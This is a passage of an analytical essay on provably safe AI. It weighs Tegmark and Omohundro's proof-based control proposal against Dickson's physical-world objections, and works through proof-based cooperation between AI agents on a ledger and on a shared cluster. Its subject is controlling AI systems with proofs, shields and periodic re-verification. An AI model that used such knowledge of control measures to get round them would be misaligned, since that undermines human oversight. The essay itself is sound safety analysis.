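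Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that when an AI system is impossible to understand, people can still require a proof that each action it recommends is safe. Even the most intelligent system can't prove a falsehood, and checking a proof takes little computation. They propose a requirement that powerful hardware run only programs that come with such proofs.

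Most of those programs would be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would translate these into code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool translated the network into Python, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Like the wrapper, this approach avoids proofs about weights, but by replacing the network. The replacement code has to handle the whole task, whereas a wrapper leaves most of it to the network.

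Their argument that no other path exists relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying the axioms has a proof. If a computer's safety has no proof, they conclude, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof. A network may be safe on all 10^18,453 prompts even if its shortest safety proof is too long for anyone to write down. The lack of a proof is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

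Tegmark and Omohundro also believe that networks of provable contracts could completely eliminate social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, by making each participant bear the costs they impose on others. A deposit shows how this could work. Each player deposits 2 points, and the contract gives a defector's deposit to the other player:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
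| Player 1 plays C | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 plays D | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns one point more than defecting whatever the other player does, so neither player needs a proof about the other's program. But the contract has changed the game, and somebody has to enforce it. Whoever enforces it must also detect defection, which is easy when the players output C or D and much harder when they share a computing cluster.

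### Objections about the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs deal with symbols, while the danger lies in the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the present state of the world to prove strong guarantees. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification mostly dismiss them.

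Biology is the clearest case. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine AI systems that design a molecule only if they can prove it safe for humans. *Formal Verification is Overrated* replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of our RNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that must be observed.

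They have three replies to the general objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. If AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit.

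The third reply seems right. In the wet-road example, anyone who reads the proof can see that it assumes braking of 6 m/s². The second is weaker, because a thief's plan needs to work only once, while a guarantee has to cover everything the thief might try. The first is correct but can leave a very weak guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1% and one decision per hour, that lower bound falls to about 12% after three months.

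In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter who appears to be Omohundro argues that people need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems so that verification is possible. The commenter also predicts great progress in automated theorem proving by 2026, which would make many safety applications possible. The work of Duclaux and colleagues supports the prediction about theorem proving, but better provers don't supply missing facts about cells or roads. Another participant strongly supports writing code together with its proofs, but still found the proposals that Dickson criticizes "wildly unrealistic".

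Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are theoretical as well as practical, and reports work in progress proving that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. As with ReLU networks, this result concerns the hardest cases, not a wrapper written to be easy to verify. The objection about the physical world does apply to the wrapper if "cooperate" refers to something outside the computer.

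### A transfer on a ledger and years of conduct

How much this matters depends on what the players want to cooperate on. Suppose each of two companies owns a digital token that is worth 1 point to its owner and 3 points to the other company. If both hand over their tokens, each company has 3 points, and if neither does, each has 1. If only one hands over its token, that company has 0 and the other has 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section.

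If the tokens are entries on a shared digital ledger, Dickson's objections hardly apply. The ledger's rules are a complete symbolic description of what a transfer does, and its current state is a public list of balances. C can mean "sign the transfer of this token", and if a wrapper holds the only key, its output can be the action itself. Software bugs in the ledger and stolen keys remain risks, and the proof doesn't cover what the token is worth outside the ledger.

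But this is also where the companies need cooperation by proof least. A smart contract, a program that the ledger runs automatically, can be written to carry out either both transfers or neither. The companies then only have to trust the contract and don't need to know anything about each other's programs. Löbian cooperation would be more useful if the tokens were on two ledgers that no single contract controls.

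Now suppose the companies' AI agents promise to share a computing cluster fairly for five years.

| | Token transfer | Five years on a shared cluster |
|---|---|---|
| World model | the rules of the ledger | machines, faults, workloads, staff and the other agent |
| Initial conditions | public balances | partly unknown |
| Specification | the token changes owner | only parts of "fair" have a formal definition |
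| Decisions to cover | 1 | about 43,800, at one per hour |

Proving that a wrapper returns C once at the start guarantees nothing about these years, because the network makes all the later decisions. The companies could instead put a shield around every decision. The shield could enforce a limit on each agent's share of the machines regardless of the network's weights, but it couldn't enforce the parts of fairness that nobody has formally defined.

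The guarantee also weakens over time. If the world model has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong each hour, a proof about the next month holds with a probability of at least 99.3%, but for a proof about all five years that bound falls to 65%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next. For the cluster, the two companies would agree on one month at a time. Monthly agreements would give them a chance to correct the world model and would limit what either can lose before the next check, but wouldn't by themselves make the model more accurate.
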